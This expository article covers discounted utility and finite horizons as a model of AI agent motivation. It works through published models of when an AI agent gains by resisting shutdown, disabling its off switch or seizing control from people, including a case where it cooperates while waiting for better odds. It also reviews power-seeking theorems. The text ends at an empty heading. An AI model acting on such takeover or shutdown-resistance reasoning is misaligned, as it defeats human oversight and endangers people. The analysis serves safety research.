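# Discounted utility maximization over a finite horizon as a model of AI agent motivation

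## The model: discounted utility summed up to a horizon

Discounted utility maximization over a finite horizon is a simple model of what an agent wants. The agent acts in steps, and a number uₜ, the utility, measures how well its goal is met at step t. The agent wants as much utility as it can get, but it gives later utility less weight. Each step of delay multiplies the weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. Only the first T steps count, where T is the horizon, and utility after that gets no weight.

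The model matters for AI safety because much of the behaviour that worries people about AI agents involves giving something up now for a possible benefit later. Examples include gathering resources, resisting shutdown and hiding aims until a better moment. Whether such behaviour is worthwhile for an agent depends on how much it cares about the future.

What exactly does the agent choose? It chooses a policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define a policy as a function from the history so far (all past actions, observations and rewards) to the next action. Because chance plays a part, one policy can lead to many different streams of utility, each with some probability. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

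u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where the sum stops at step T−1. Only the ratios between the weights matter: multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was. When a training process or an environment supplies the number uₜ, its usual name is reward, and the arithmetic is the same.

Adding up utilities assumes that the agent has no preference for patterns over time, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. A steady stream of utility and one that rises and falls sharply are equally good if they have the same discounted total.

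### Where the formula comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in a 1937 article. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure utility by watching how a person spreads spending over time, and that he used discounting as a means to that end. His formula is an integral from 0 to an end date b, so it had a finite horizon from the start. He also thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a quantity. Economists adopted the formula anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula.

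In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a general method for finding the best policy in multi-stage problems. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward by trial and error, builds on both dynamic programming and discounted utility. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the usual practice of using a fixed γ below 1 for endless tasks and γ = 1 for tasks divided into episodes of bounded length. Without discounting, a steady reward in an endless task adds up to infinity, so a good policy can tie with a mediocre one. An agent with a finite horizon T doesn't have this problem, so its γ can be 1. If its γ is lower, that reflects the agent's patience, not mathematical convenience.

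### What the discount factor does

The discount factor γ can be converted to a half-life, the delay after which utility counts half as much. The half-life is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, which is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. This small increase in γ therefore makes the agent about ten times as patient.

A related measure is the effective horizon, the delay within which nearly all of the agent's total weight falls. People often give it as 1/(1−γ), which is right as an order of magnitude, though with no cutoff the first 1/(1−γ) steps hold only about 63% of the weight when γ is near 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes the idea exact by first fixing the share ε that one is willing to ignore. For a constant γ the effective horizon is then the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. With ε at 5%, it comes to roughly three times the rule of thumb:

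| γ | Half-life (steps) | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how long a step is. A γ of 0.99 gives a half-life of about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if a step is one second and about 69 years if a step is one year.

With a cutoff at T and γ < 1, the first n steps carry a share (1−γⁿ)/(1−γᵀ) of the total weight. Suppose T = 100 and an agent could get the same utility at every step, but instead gets none for the first ten, say because it spends them acquiring resources. At γ = 0.99 those ten steps carry 15% of the weight, so the agent's discounted total is higher only if utility rises by more than about 18% over the remaining ninety. At γ = 0.9 they carry 65%, and later utility would have to nearly triple. At γ =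 1 they carry only 10%.

The discount factor γ matters more when the effective horizon is shorter than T, and the cutoff matters more when T is shorter. With γ = 0.9 and T = 1,000, the cutoff hardly matters because steps that far ahead get almost no weight. With γ = 0.999 and T = 50, discounting hardly matters because the last step counts 95% as much as the first.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

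The same weights also fit an agent that has no preference for the present. If the episode has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, it lasts long enough for the agent to receive utility t steps away with probability γᵗ, so an undiscounted expectation gives that utility a weight of γᵗ. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for one more step, and writes it as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, or risk per unit of time. On this reading, an episode with γ = 0.99 has a 1% chance of ending at each step, an average length of 100 steps and an even chance of lasting about 69.

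This idea is older than the discounted utility formula. Frederick and colleagues quote the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 attributed thrift partly to living safely and wrote that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals."

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, poses a similar problem. The owner of a gold-mining machine must decide at each stage which of two mines to work, and each use may permanently wreck the machine. The problem contains no discount factor, but the chance that the machine survives multiplies all the gold it could dig up afterwards, much as γ would. An important difference is that the risk in Bellman's problem depends on which mine the owner picks.

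A preference and a risk lead to the same choices only as long as the agent cannot affect the risk. An agent that discounts because it might cease to exist has a reason to make that less likely. If γ reflects only a preference for early utility, it gives the agent no such reason, though the agent may have other reasons to protect itself. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for utility now over utility later.

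### Fading out and cutting off

Discounting shrinks the weight of future utility but never brings it to zero. At γ = 0.99, utility 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.000043, so a prize of a million units at that distance is worth about 43 units today, and the agent would give up 40 units now to secure it. If the horizon ends before step 1,000, the prize is worth nothing to the agent, however large it is.

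This contrast is sharpest when the stakes can grow without limit. Leike assumes that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so everything from step n onward can contribute at most a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible total. After a few effective horizons, the remainder can change a choice only if the options were already nearly tied.

A cutoff can also be either a fixed deadline or a sliding window that always ends the same number of steps ahead. After 90 steps, an agent whose deadline was 100 steps away has 10 left, while an agent with a 100-step window still has 100. Lattimore and Hutter call the first kind of cutoff "fixed lifetime" and the second "constant horizon". The two agents can start with identical weights and end up behaving very differently.

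### Working backwards from a deadline

An agent runs a workshop for three steps, with γ = 0.9. In each step it can either work, which yields utility equal to the workshop's capacity c, or build, which yields no utility in that step but doubles the capacity from the next step on.

One could list every sequence of choices and compare the totals. There are eight sequences here, but with twenty steps there would be over a million. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it led to. So one can solve the last step first, use its value to solve the step before it, and continue back to the start. This method, called backward induction, avoids comparing every sequence.

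| Steps left | Value of working now | Value of building now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | work |
| 2 | c + 0.9 × c = 1.9c | 0.9 × 2c = 1.8c | work |
| 3 | c + 0.9 × 1.9c = 2.71c | 0.9 × 1.9 × 2c = 3.42c | build |

The best plan is to build once and then work twice. The agent's goal and discount factor stay the same throughout, and its behaviour changes because the deadline is closer. If it builds with three steps left, it can use the extra capacity for two steps, which is enough to make up for the step spent building, but if it builds with two steps left, it can use the capacity for only one, which is not quite enough.

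Whether the agent builds also depends on its patience. In the same calculation with other values of γ, the agent builds at the start only if γ is above about 0.62. With two steps left, building isn't worthwhile for any γ below 1, because the deadline is too close.

When the agent stops building after one step, it is following the plan it made at the start. This property is called time consistency, meaning that if nothing unexpected happens, the agent still wants to follow the plan it made earlier.

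If the same agent has a sliding window of three steps, it builds, intending to work from the next step on. At the next step the window has moved, so there are still three steps to go and building is again the best choice according to the table. The agent builds forever and never gets any utility. Lattimore and Hutter give a simpler example, in which an agent can stop at any time for a one-off payoff that starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With a two-step window, the agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects a payoff. An agent with no cutoff and γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and gets 3/4.

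Removing the cutoff does not always solve the problem, however. In the workshop, each round of building doubles capacity while discounting reduces value by only a tenth, so without a deadline it is always better to build for one more round than to start work. Frederick and colleagues mention a related result about saving, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans named the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

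### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

People do not seem to discount by a constant factor. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so the rate falls steeply as the delay grows.

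Hyperbolic discounting captures this pattern. It weights utility at delay D by 1/(1+kD), where k is a positive number and a larger k means less patience. For simplicity, this example counts dollars as utility and sets k to 0.2 per day. $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are pushed back 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. If it recalculates the discounts each day from that day, it will switch to the $100 once the 30 days are up.

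A constant γ never produces this preference reversal. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so their order stays the same. Among weights that depend only on the delay, exponential weights alone are time-consistent, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to Robert Strotz in 1955.

The human evidence is weaker than the textbook example suggests. Many people choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, and also $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. But Frederick and colleagues note that the experiments they cite for this asked both questions at the same time, so it was an assumption that the same people would switch after the 30 days had passed. In their comparison across studies, the decline in discount rates also disappears when they exclude studies with horizons of a year or less.

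Hyperbolic weights can also be rational. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou about an agent that faces a constant risk of unknown size. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its expected chance of surviving to delay D is 1/(1+kD). The chance is hyperbolic in D because long survival is evidence of a low risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a hyperbolic form from the wider family of gamma distributions and shows how the agent's belief changes over time.

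In the example, an agent that has updated its estimate of the risk after 30 uneventful days values $110 tomorrow at 110 × 7/7.2, or about $107, so it waits as planned. Uncertainty about the risk therefore explains why the two questions get different answers on the same day, but not why anyone would abandon the plan a month later. To abandon it, the agent would have to return to its original discount curve every day instead of updating its estimate of the risk.

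### Caring, planning and training

The weights in an agent's sum determine how far ahead it cares, which can be more or less than how far ahead it is able to plan. An agent might predict the year after its deadline in great detail and give that year no weight. A chess program might search only a few moves deep even though its goal is to win a game that ends forty moves later. Lattimore and Hutter group such fixed-depth search together with sliding windows because both lead to the same choices, and they add that it seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in games. On a faster computer, though, the program would look further ahead with the same goal, while an agent that gave no weight to later moves would have no use for the extra depth.

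An agent can care about the distant future without planning equally far ahead. Leike proves that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and two policies agree for the next n steps, their values differ by at most the share of discount weight that lies beyond those steps. At γ = 0.99 with no cutoff, an agent could follow the best policy for 299 steps, act at random from then on, and lose no more than 5% of the largest possible total.

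The γ used in training is distinct from a γ that describes an agent's motives. Fedus and colleagues observe that researchers have come to treat the training γ as a hyperparameter, a setting to adjust until learning goes well, partly because its size affects how stable the learning is. Pitis adds that a fixed γ was originally adopted for practical reasons and had not been shown to be a suitable model of preferences in general. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 is choosing how much later rewards count in favour of earlier actions during training. Whether the trained system has motives with that γ, or any motives of this form, is a separate empirical question.

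## Whether to seize control: a worked calculation

Suppose an AI agent has motives of this form and people can switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a model, simple enough to solve by hand, of when the agent gains by taking that power away from them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do roughly everything people can.) If the agent cooperates, it earns utility r at every step, but at each step there is a probability p that people shut it down permanently, after which its utility is zero. If it confronts them, for instance by disabling its off switch, it loses utility C once and never faces that risk again. The original model has an infinite horizon, so the discount factor γ must be below 1.

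### Two values and two thresholds

It is easiest to set r = 1, so that a cost of 10 means ten steps' worth of utility. A cooperating agent gets its utility at step 0 for certain and is still running at step t with probability (1−p)ᵗ. Its expected total is

V(cooperate) = 1 + γ(1−p) + γ²(1−p)² + … = 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

The risk of shutdown works as a second discount factor on top of the agent's own. An agent that confronts at step 0 earns nothing in that step, pays C, and then collects utility at every later step:

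V(confront) = −C + γ + γ² + … = −C + γ/(1−γ).

Saklakov calls the difference between the two the confrontation incentive, Δ. Each later step contributes a gain of its discount weight γᵗ times 1−(1−p)ᵗ, the chance that people would have shut down a cooperating agent by then. Δ is the sum of these gains minus both C and the single step of utility that the agent forgoes while it takes over.

With C = 0 the two values are equal when γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ(1−p)). Cross-multiplying and collecting terms gives (1−γ)² = pγ², and taking square roots gives 1−γ = γ√p. The patience threshold is therefore

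γ* = 1/(1+√p),

which is the same number as Saklakov's (1−√p)/(1−p). At a shutdown risk of 1% per step, γ* is about 0.91, a half-life of seven steps. Any agent more patient than that gains by confronting if it costs nothing. An agent with γ = 0.5 never gains, whatever the risk. Even if shutdown after the first step were certain, it would only break even.

For a given γ and p, the largest cost worth paying is

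C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = 1% this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps of utility to be rid of a 1% risk. The formula gives these values of C* for other cases (a negative number means that the agent would not confront even for free):

| γ | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.75 | 89.8 |
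| 0.999 | 499 | 908 | 989 |

The discount factor affects the decision much more than the risk does in this calculation. Even at a risk of only one in a thousand, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 moves the agent from refusing a takeover that requires no steps to spending hundreds of steps on one.

The patience threshold γ* exists only because an agent that confronts loses step 0's utility, even when C is zero. If the agent could keep accruing utility during the takeover, confronting at zero C would be worthwhile at any γ above zero, because it would remove a risk without any loss. γ* therefore reflects how long the takeover interrupts the agent's work. Suppose that a step is a day and the risk is 1% per day. An agent that loses a day needs a half-life of about a week before confronting is worthwhile. If it loses only an hour, the required half-life drops to about 34 hours, calculated in hourly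 steps with the same daily risk.

There is no upper limit on C*. As γ approaches 1, the value of cooperating levels off at 1/p, which is 100 steps at a 1% risk, while the value of being safe from shutdown keeps growing. A cost of 50 deters an agent with γ = 0.99, but confronting is the better choice again once γ exceeds about 0.9902. A cost of 1,000 stops deterring the agent at about γ = 0.9991. Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one that objects to seizing power, by a C so large that Δ is always negative, which directly implies that the agent never confronts. But in this model, an agent with a strong but finite objection would still confront if its γ were close enough to 1.

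### With a deadline

A hard cutoff changes that last result. The finite version below is a new calculation and does not appear in Saklakov's paper. With a cutoff at T, the agent compares

−C + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹

with

1 + γ(1−p) + … + (γ(1−p))ᵀ⁻¹.

When γ = 0.99, p = 1% and C = 0, confronting is worth 12.99 and cooperating 13.08 at T = 15. At T = 16 the values are 13.85 and 13.82, so this is the shortest horizon at which confronting is better for the agent. Saklakov counts the incentive to confront as significant only if it is at least 5% of the value of cooperating, which first happens at T = 23. At T = 100, confronting gains the agent 18.9 steps of utility over cooperating.

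The table gives the gain from a free takeover at p = 1%, in steps of utility:

| Cutoff T | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.77 | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| 16 | −0.58 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 50 | −0.20 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 100 | −0.17 | 18.9 | 35.6 |
| 1,000 | −0.17 | 48.7 | 899 |
| none | −0.17 | 48.7 | no limit |

At γ = 0.9, no horizon is long enough to make confronting worthwhile. Without discounting, an agent that cooperates for T steps under a small per-step risk p loses about pT(T−1)/2 steps of utility, while one that confronts loses one step. The break-even horizon is therefore roughly √(2/p). The last two columns nearly agree at short horizons. At p = 1%, confronting first becomes worthwhile at T = 15 without discounting, only one step sooner than at γ = 0.99.

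The right-hand column also shows that a deadline, unlike discounting, limits how much utility the agent will give up to escape a risk, however patient it is. If only 100 steps count, the limit for a 1% risk is 35.6 steps of utility. For any horizon T, the limit is less than T steps of utility, because at most T−1 steps are left to protect. A finite objection to seizing control can therefore be enough to deter the agent, as long as the objection is worth T steps of utility and control brings no more utility per step than cooperation did.

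Saklakov argues that the agent will confront either immediately or never. If confronting is worthwhile, waiting only exposes the agent to more risk, and if it isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. With a fixed deadline, too, an agent that can confront from the start does so at step 0 or not at all. If the opportunity arises only later, the decision depends on the number of steps left, so an agent with γ = 0.99 and a deadline at step 100 would ignore a free takeover that first became possible at step 90. An agent with a sliding window of 100 steps would still take it, and would gain the same 18.9 steps as at step 0.

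### When the prize is larger

So far control has brought the agent safety and nothing else. Many worries about takeover concern an agent that could do far more for its goal afterwards. Suppose that taking over takes d steps, during which the agent gets no utility, and then multiplies its utility per step by G for good. Ignoring the risk of shutdown, this beats carrying on as before if γᵈG is greater than 1, which means

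d < ln G / ln(1/γ).

The longest wait the agent will accept, measured in half-lives, is the base-2 logarithm of G. Doubling the prize extends that limit by one half-life, so the agent will wait only a modest time even for an enormous prize.

The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An informal estimate from an online discussion starts with the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and multiplies it by roughly 100 because the agent would be left undisturbed, giving a payoff of about 10³⁰. This is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so the agent would wait up to about 100 half-lives for it. If the half-life were one second, the agent would reject any takeover that took longer than 100 seconds, but if it were a year, the agent would wait up to a century. The half-life would have to be under two days to make a six-month plan unattractive.

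These figures assume that the agent gives up one unit of utility today to pursue the prize. If it gives up only a millionth of a unit, it will wait 20 half-lives longer, and if it gives up nothing, it will accept any delay, because a discounted prize still has some value. The estimate is therefore reassuring about plans that take the agent away from its work, but much less so about a plan it can start with a phone call. Reducing the chance of success to one in a million shortens the longest acceptable wait by only 20 half-lives, to 80.

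With a hard cutoff, the agent has no reason to make the phone call if the prize would come too late. For an agent with γ = 0.99 that gets nothing while it takes over, the longest worthwhile delays are:

| Utility multiplied by | No cutoff | Cutoff at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 229 steps | 84 steps |
| 1,000 | 687 steps | 99 steps |
| 10³⁰ | 6,873 steps | 99 steps |

A cutoff gives no such protection against a takeover that can finish before it. If the prize is 10³⁰, the agent will give up all utility in its first 99 steps to get the prize at the hundredth. A designer who relies on a cutoff has to know roughly how fast a takeover could happen. G may also depend on the time available, since resources can grow when reinvested.

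In a February 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an "adequate time horizon" among the preconditions. The agent needs time to gain the power and to use it. In his example, a coding task is due in ten minutes, and breaking into extra computers might help in principle but would take too long. Carlsmith expects the most worrying kinds of power-seeking to require a decent amount of patience. He thinks many useful tasks don't call for that much, though some do, such as helping a company grow over five years.

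### If the attempt can fail

Saklakov assumes that an agent that confronts people always wins, and says that this is to keep the analysis simple. Relaxing the assumption takes one more symbol. Let the attempt succeed with probability s, and let failure mean immediate shutdown. The value of confronting becomes −C + sγ/(1−γ). If C is zero, the agent should try only if s exceeds the value of cooperating divided by γ/(1−γ). At p = 1% the required chances of success are:

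| γ | No cutoff | Cutoff at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 65% |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | 64% |

Without a deadline, a patient enough agent will try to seize control at almost any odds. It expects people to shut it down eventually if it cooperates, so it has a limited amount to lose and an almost unlimited amount to gain. With a deadline 100 steps away, even an agent that doesn't discount at all needs nearly a two-in-three chance of success before it will try. This seems to me the deadline's most useful effect in the model, because real takeover attempts would presumably be risky.

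In Carlsmith's more detailed breakdown, an agent compares its best "rogue" option with its best ordinary one, based on the chance of success, the value of the power gained, its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, its dislike of failing, and how satisfied it would be without trying. In Saklakov's model, C covers the dislike of what the agent would have to do, but nothing covers the dislike of failing. If failure brings a loss worth 100 steps of utility on top of shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.99 and no cutoff needs a 76% chance of success instead of 51%. Assuming certain success amounts to assuming that a superintelligent system can take over very easily and by many different routes, a scenario in the older literature that Carlsmith connects to the neglect of failure.

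In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a compatible result without discounting. His agents maximize expected utility over final outcomes, and they choose between a safe position and a gamble that leads either to a more powerful position or to a bad outcome. If more power would improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals, the agent takes the gamble when the risk is small enough. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He leaves open how likely an agent with unknown goals is to seek power when its chances are limited and failure would leave it much worse off. The percentages above apply only to an agent whose utility per step is known and constant.

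Once attempts can fail, the agent may also have reason to wait. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk has a 60% chance of succeeding today and a 90% chance after 20 more steps of cooperation. Never trying is worth 50.3, trying today is worth 59.4, and cooperating for 20 steps before trying is worth 76.2. During those 20 steps, the agent behaves just like an agent with no such plan. If the same agent has a deadline 40 steps away, the waiting plan is worth 27.0 and never trying is worth 27.8, so it cooperates to the end. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that growing capabilities would complicate his argument for acting at once.

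### When the risk and the cost can change

The model keeps p the same however the agent behaves. Potapov (2026) objects to this in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, a direct reply to Saklakov. Potapov imagines an AI system that gradually builds its own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. Early on it depends on people for precision parts and equipment, so fighting them would be very damaging and would cut off those supplies. As it becomes more self-sufficient, people lose the ability to shut it down, and p falls towards zero without a fight. A patient agent can therefore have a reason to cooperate first.

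Potapov makes the argument without numbers, but a simple case shows when it works. Let the risk be 1% per step for the first 50 steps and zero after that. At γ = 0.99, the value of cooperation rises from 50.25 to 68.5, and the largest loss of utility the agent would accept in order to confront falls from 48.75 to 30.5. If confronting always succeeds, very patient agents still prefer it, because a cooperating agent has only a 60.5% chance of surviving the first 50 steps. If confronting can fail, an agent with γ close to 1 cooperates when its chance of winning is below about 60.5%. If the risk never fell, the same agent would fight at almost any odds. So Potapov's conclusion requires adding both a falling risk and a real chance of defeat to the original model. The calculation doesn't show whether building an independent industry in space is a realistic way to reduce the risk, and Potapov describes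 it as a project of decades to centuries.

The risk also depends on what people expect. Saklakov adds a simple game in which people either trust the agent or try to shut it down first, and each side knows the other's incentives. If Δ is negative, mutual restraint can be stable, since the agent would lose by fighting and people would lose a useful system by shutting it down. If Δ is zero or positive, people who understand this have reason to strike first. He keeps Δ fixed in the game but notes that an agent expecting an attack in effect faces a higher p. In the earlier table, if people's fear raises p from 1% to 10% per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 is willing to give up 89.8 steps to escape the risk, up from 48.75.

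By the same criterion, peace could be stable with an agent whose goals are not aligned at all, if everyone knows that it cares about only the next 15 steps. But this is hard to know. Potapov points out that people may be unable to commit credibly to continued cooperation, and that an AI system may be unable to show credibly that it won't exploit an opening.

A choice between full confrontation and full compliance also leaves out less demanding ways to lower the risk. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats people's power to override an agent as a hindrance to almost any goal it might have, and argues that whether the agent removes people, complies, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on how much it must sacrifice for each. In Saklakov's formulas, at γ = 0.99, halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of cooperating from 50.25 to 66.9, so the agent would give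 up as much as 16.6 steps of utility to achieve it. With a deadline at T = 100, it would give up as much as 8.5. An agent that would lose too much through confrontation may therefore still benefit from becoming hard to replace.

Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see nothing useful in being corrected. Saklakov builds in the same limit by giving shutdown a value of zero. If the agent expected people to shut it down mostly when it was about to do damage by its own standards, some of those shutdowns would save it from negative utility, so removing the risk of shutdown would be worth less to it.

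### What control is worth afterwards

Saklakov assumes the agent earns the same r before and after taking over, but its utility per step could rise or fall. It might fall if people supply part of what the agent needs. The minimum share of utility the agent must keep is calculated the same way as the minimum chance of success. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, a takeover with no added utility penalty still raises the agent's expected utility if it keeps more than 51% of its former utility per step. With a deadline at T = 100, it has to keep 70%.

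Once the agent has control, patience can work in people's favour. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economic models of bandits and predatory governments to a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare. The system wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. If people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival, it can take whatever it likes, but taking everything leaves them unable to produce more. A patient system therefore takes some of their output and leaves them enough to keep working. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they have nowhere else to go, and the system is myopic.

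Suppose people produce one unit per step, and the agent can take either half of it, which does no lasting harm, or all of it, which ends production. Taking half forever is worth 0.5/(1−γ), or 50 units at γ = 0.99, while taking everything is worth one unit, so the agent prefers to take everything only if γ is below 0.5. If it has a fixed deadline, a patient agent takes half at every step until the last and then takes everything, because it gives no weight to what happens afterward. A short horizon can thus remove the agent's reason to seize control, but also its reason to be careful with any control it already has.

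Thompson's argument works only as long as people produce something that the system can't get more easily without them. Saklakov's model doesn't include anything like that, so an agent that has taken over loses nothing if people disappear.

### How far the result generalizes

Saklakov's first proposition is much broader than his formulas support. It says that for "almost all reward functions" an agent without built-in objections has a positive incentive to confront, the only exceptions being strange goals that favour shutdown. But the threshold he derives shortly afterwards allows ordinary exceptions. An agent with γ = 0.9, a constant positive utility per step and a 1% risk loses by confronting, even at zero cost, because it is not patient enough. A high enough cost has the same effect on a patient agent.

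Saklakov bases the proposition on theorems by Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which concern what is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. Clark notes that the result covers most of these reward functions, not all of them, so Saklakov's "almost all" is a stronger claim. Saklakov is also inconsistent about the source, crediting the "almost surely" version of the result to Turner and colleagues in one footnote and to a different group's paper on off switches in another.

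Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if the theorems show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, more argument is needed to conclude that they would disempower humanity to do it. Saklakov's model builds in this step by making confronting people the agent's only way to make itself safe. An agent with other ways to lower the risk, or with other things it values, could want to keep running and still have no reason to take over.

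## Randomly drawn goals: theorems on power and the discount factor

Saklakov's calculation applies to an agent with one known goal, which yields the same utility at every step. People may not know what a future AI system will want, so researchers have also asked what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Some of its theorems hold for every discount factor γ, but the ones about shutdown assume the agent doesn't discount.

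### A small world with an off state

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite number of states and actions, and the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there.

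In this small example, the agent makes a single choice at the start, and a second one if it stays on:

```
          +--> Off (forever)
Start ----+
          +--> Hall ----+--> Room A (forever)
                        |
                        +--> Room B (forever)
```

The off state has a reward like any other state, and that reward keeps counting toward the agent's utility after shutdown. One can think of it as how well the agent's goal is met in a world where the agent is off. In Saklakov's model, this reward is always zero.

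Suppose the rewards of Off, the hall and the two rooms are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives 24 possible goals. If the agent shuts down, its discounted average reward per step is the reward of Off. If it stays on, the average is 1−γ times the reward of the hall plus γ times the reward of the better room. The table shows for how many of the 24 goals staying on is better. In the last column, the agent may also remain in the hall forever.

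| γ | Hall is only a passage | Agent can remain in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 14 | 14 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 14 | 16 |
| above 2/3 | 16 | 18 |

A very impatient agent compares only Off and the hall, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. A patient agent cares mostly about its final state. With three possible final states, Off is the best for a third of the goals, and with four it is the best for a quarter. The remaining goals favour staying on.

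### The symmetry argument

The proofs pair up goals rather than listing cases like this. Suppose the agent can remain in the hall, and consider any goal that makes shutdown the better choice. If we swap the rewards of Off and the hall, the agent can get Off's old rewards by remaining in the hall, while shutting down yields only the hall's old rewards, so staying on is better. Different goals remain different after the swap, so staying on is better under at least as many goals as shutdown is. The argument does not depend on γ.

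The swap doesn't work if the agent can only pass through the hall, because it can't stay there to collect the reward. Most goals can then favour shutting down. With rewards of 0, 5, 8 and 9 and γ = 0.5, 14 of the 24 goals do. An agent that shuts down can receive 8 at every step, whereas one that stays on has to average the hall's reward with a room's. For γ close to 1, 16 goals again favour staying on and 8 favour shutting down.

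The theorems divide in the same way. Those that hold for every γ require the larger branch to contain a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues describe this condition as hard to satisfy. Their other theorems are for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and the route doesn't matter. These require only that one branch lead to more final states, or to more cycles that the agent can repeat forever.

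The shutdown result belongs to this second group. Off is a single final state, so if the agent could end up in several others, avoiding Off is best for most goals. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

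How close γ must be to 1 depends on how far away the other options are. Suppose Off has a reward of 2, the best room has a reward of 3, and the agent gets no reward on the way there. The agent stays on only if γ is above 0.67 when the room is one step away, 0.96 when it is ten steps away, and 0.996 when it is a hundred steps away.

"Most goals" here means most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states, regardless of how probable each one is. The paper notes that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

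### Power as average achievable value

To say that an agent seeks power, one needs a measure of power that doesn't depend on a particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* takes the best discounted total that an agent could achieve from a state and averages it over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

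If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no choices has a POWER of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between n permanent states has a POWER of n/(n+1), the expected value of the largest of n such rewards. In the example, Off has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall has 2/3, whatever γ is.

Staying on therefore always seeks power in the example, even when most goals favour shutdown, so the definition doesn't automatically make power-seeking optimal. The paper gives a case with γ approaching 1 in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of the goals and is a detour for the rest.

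### Short-term and long-term power

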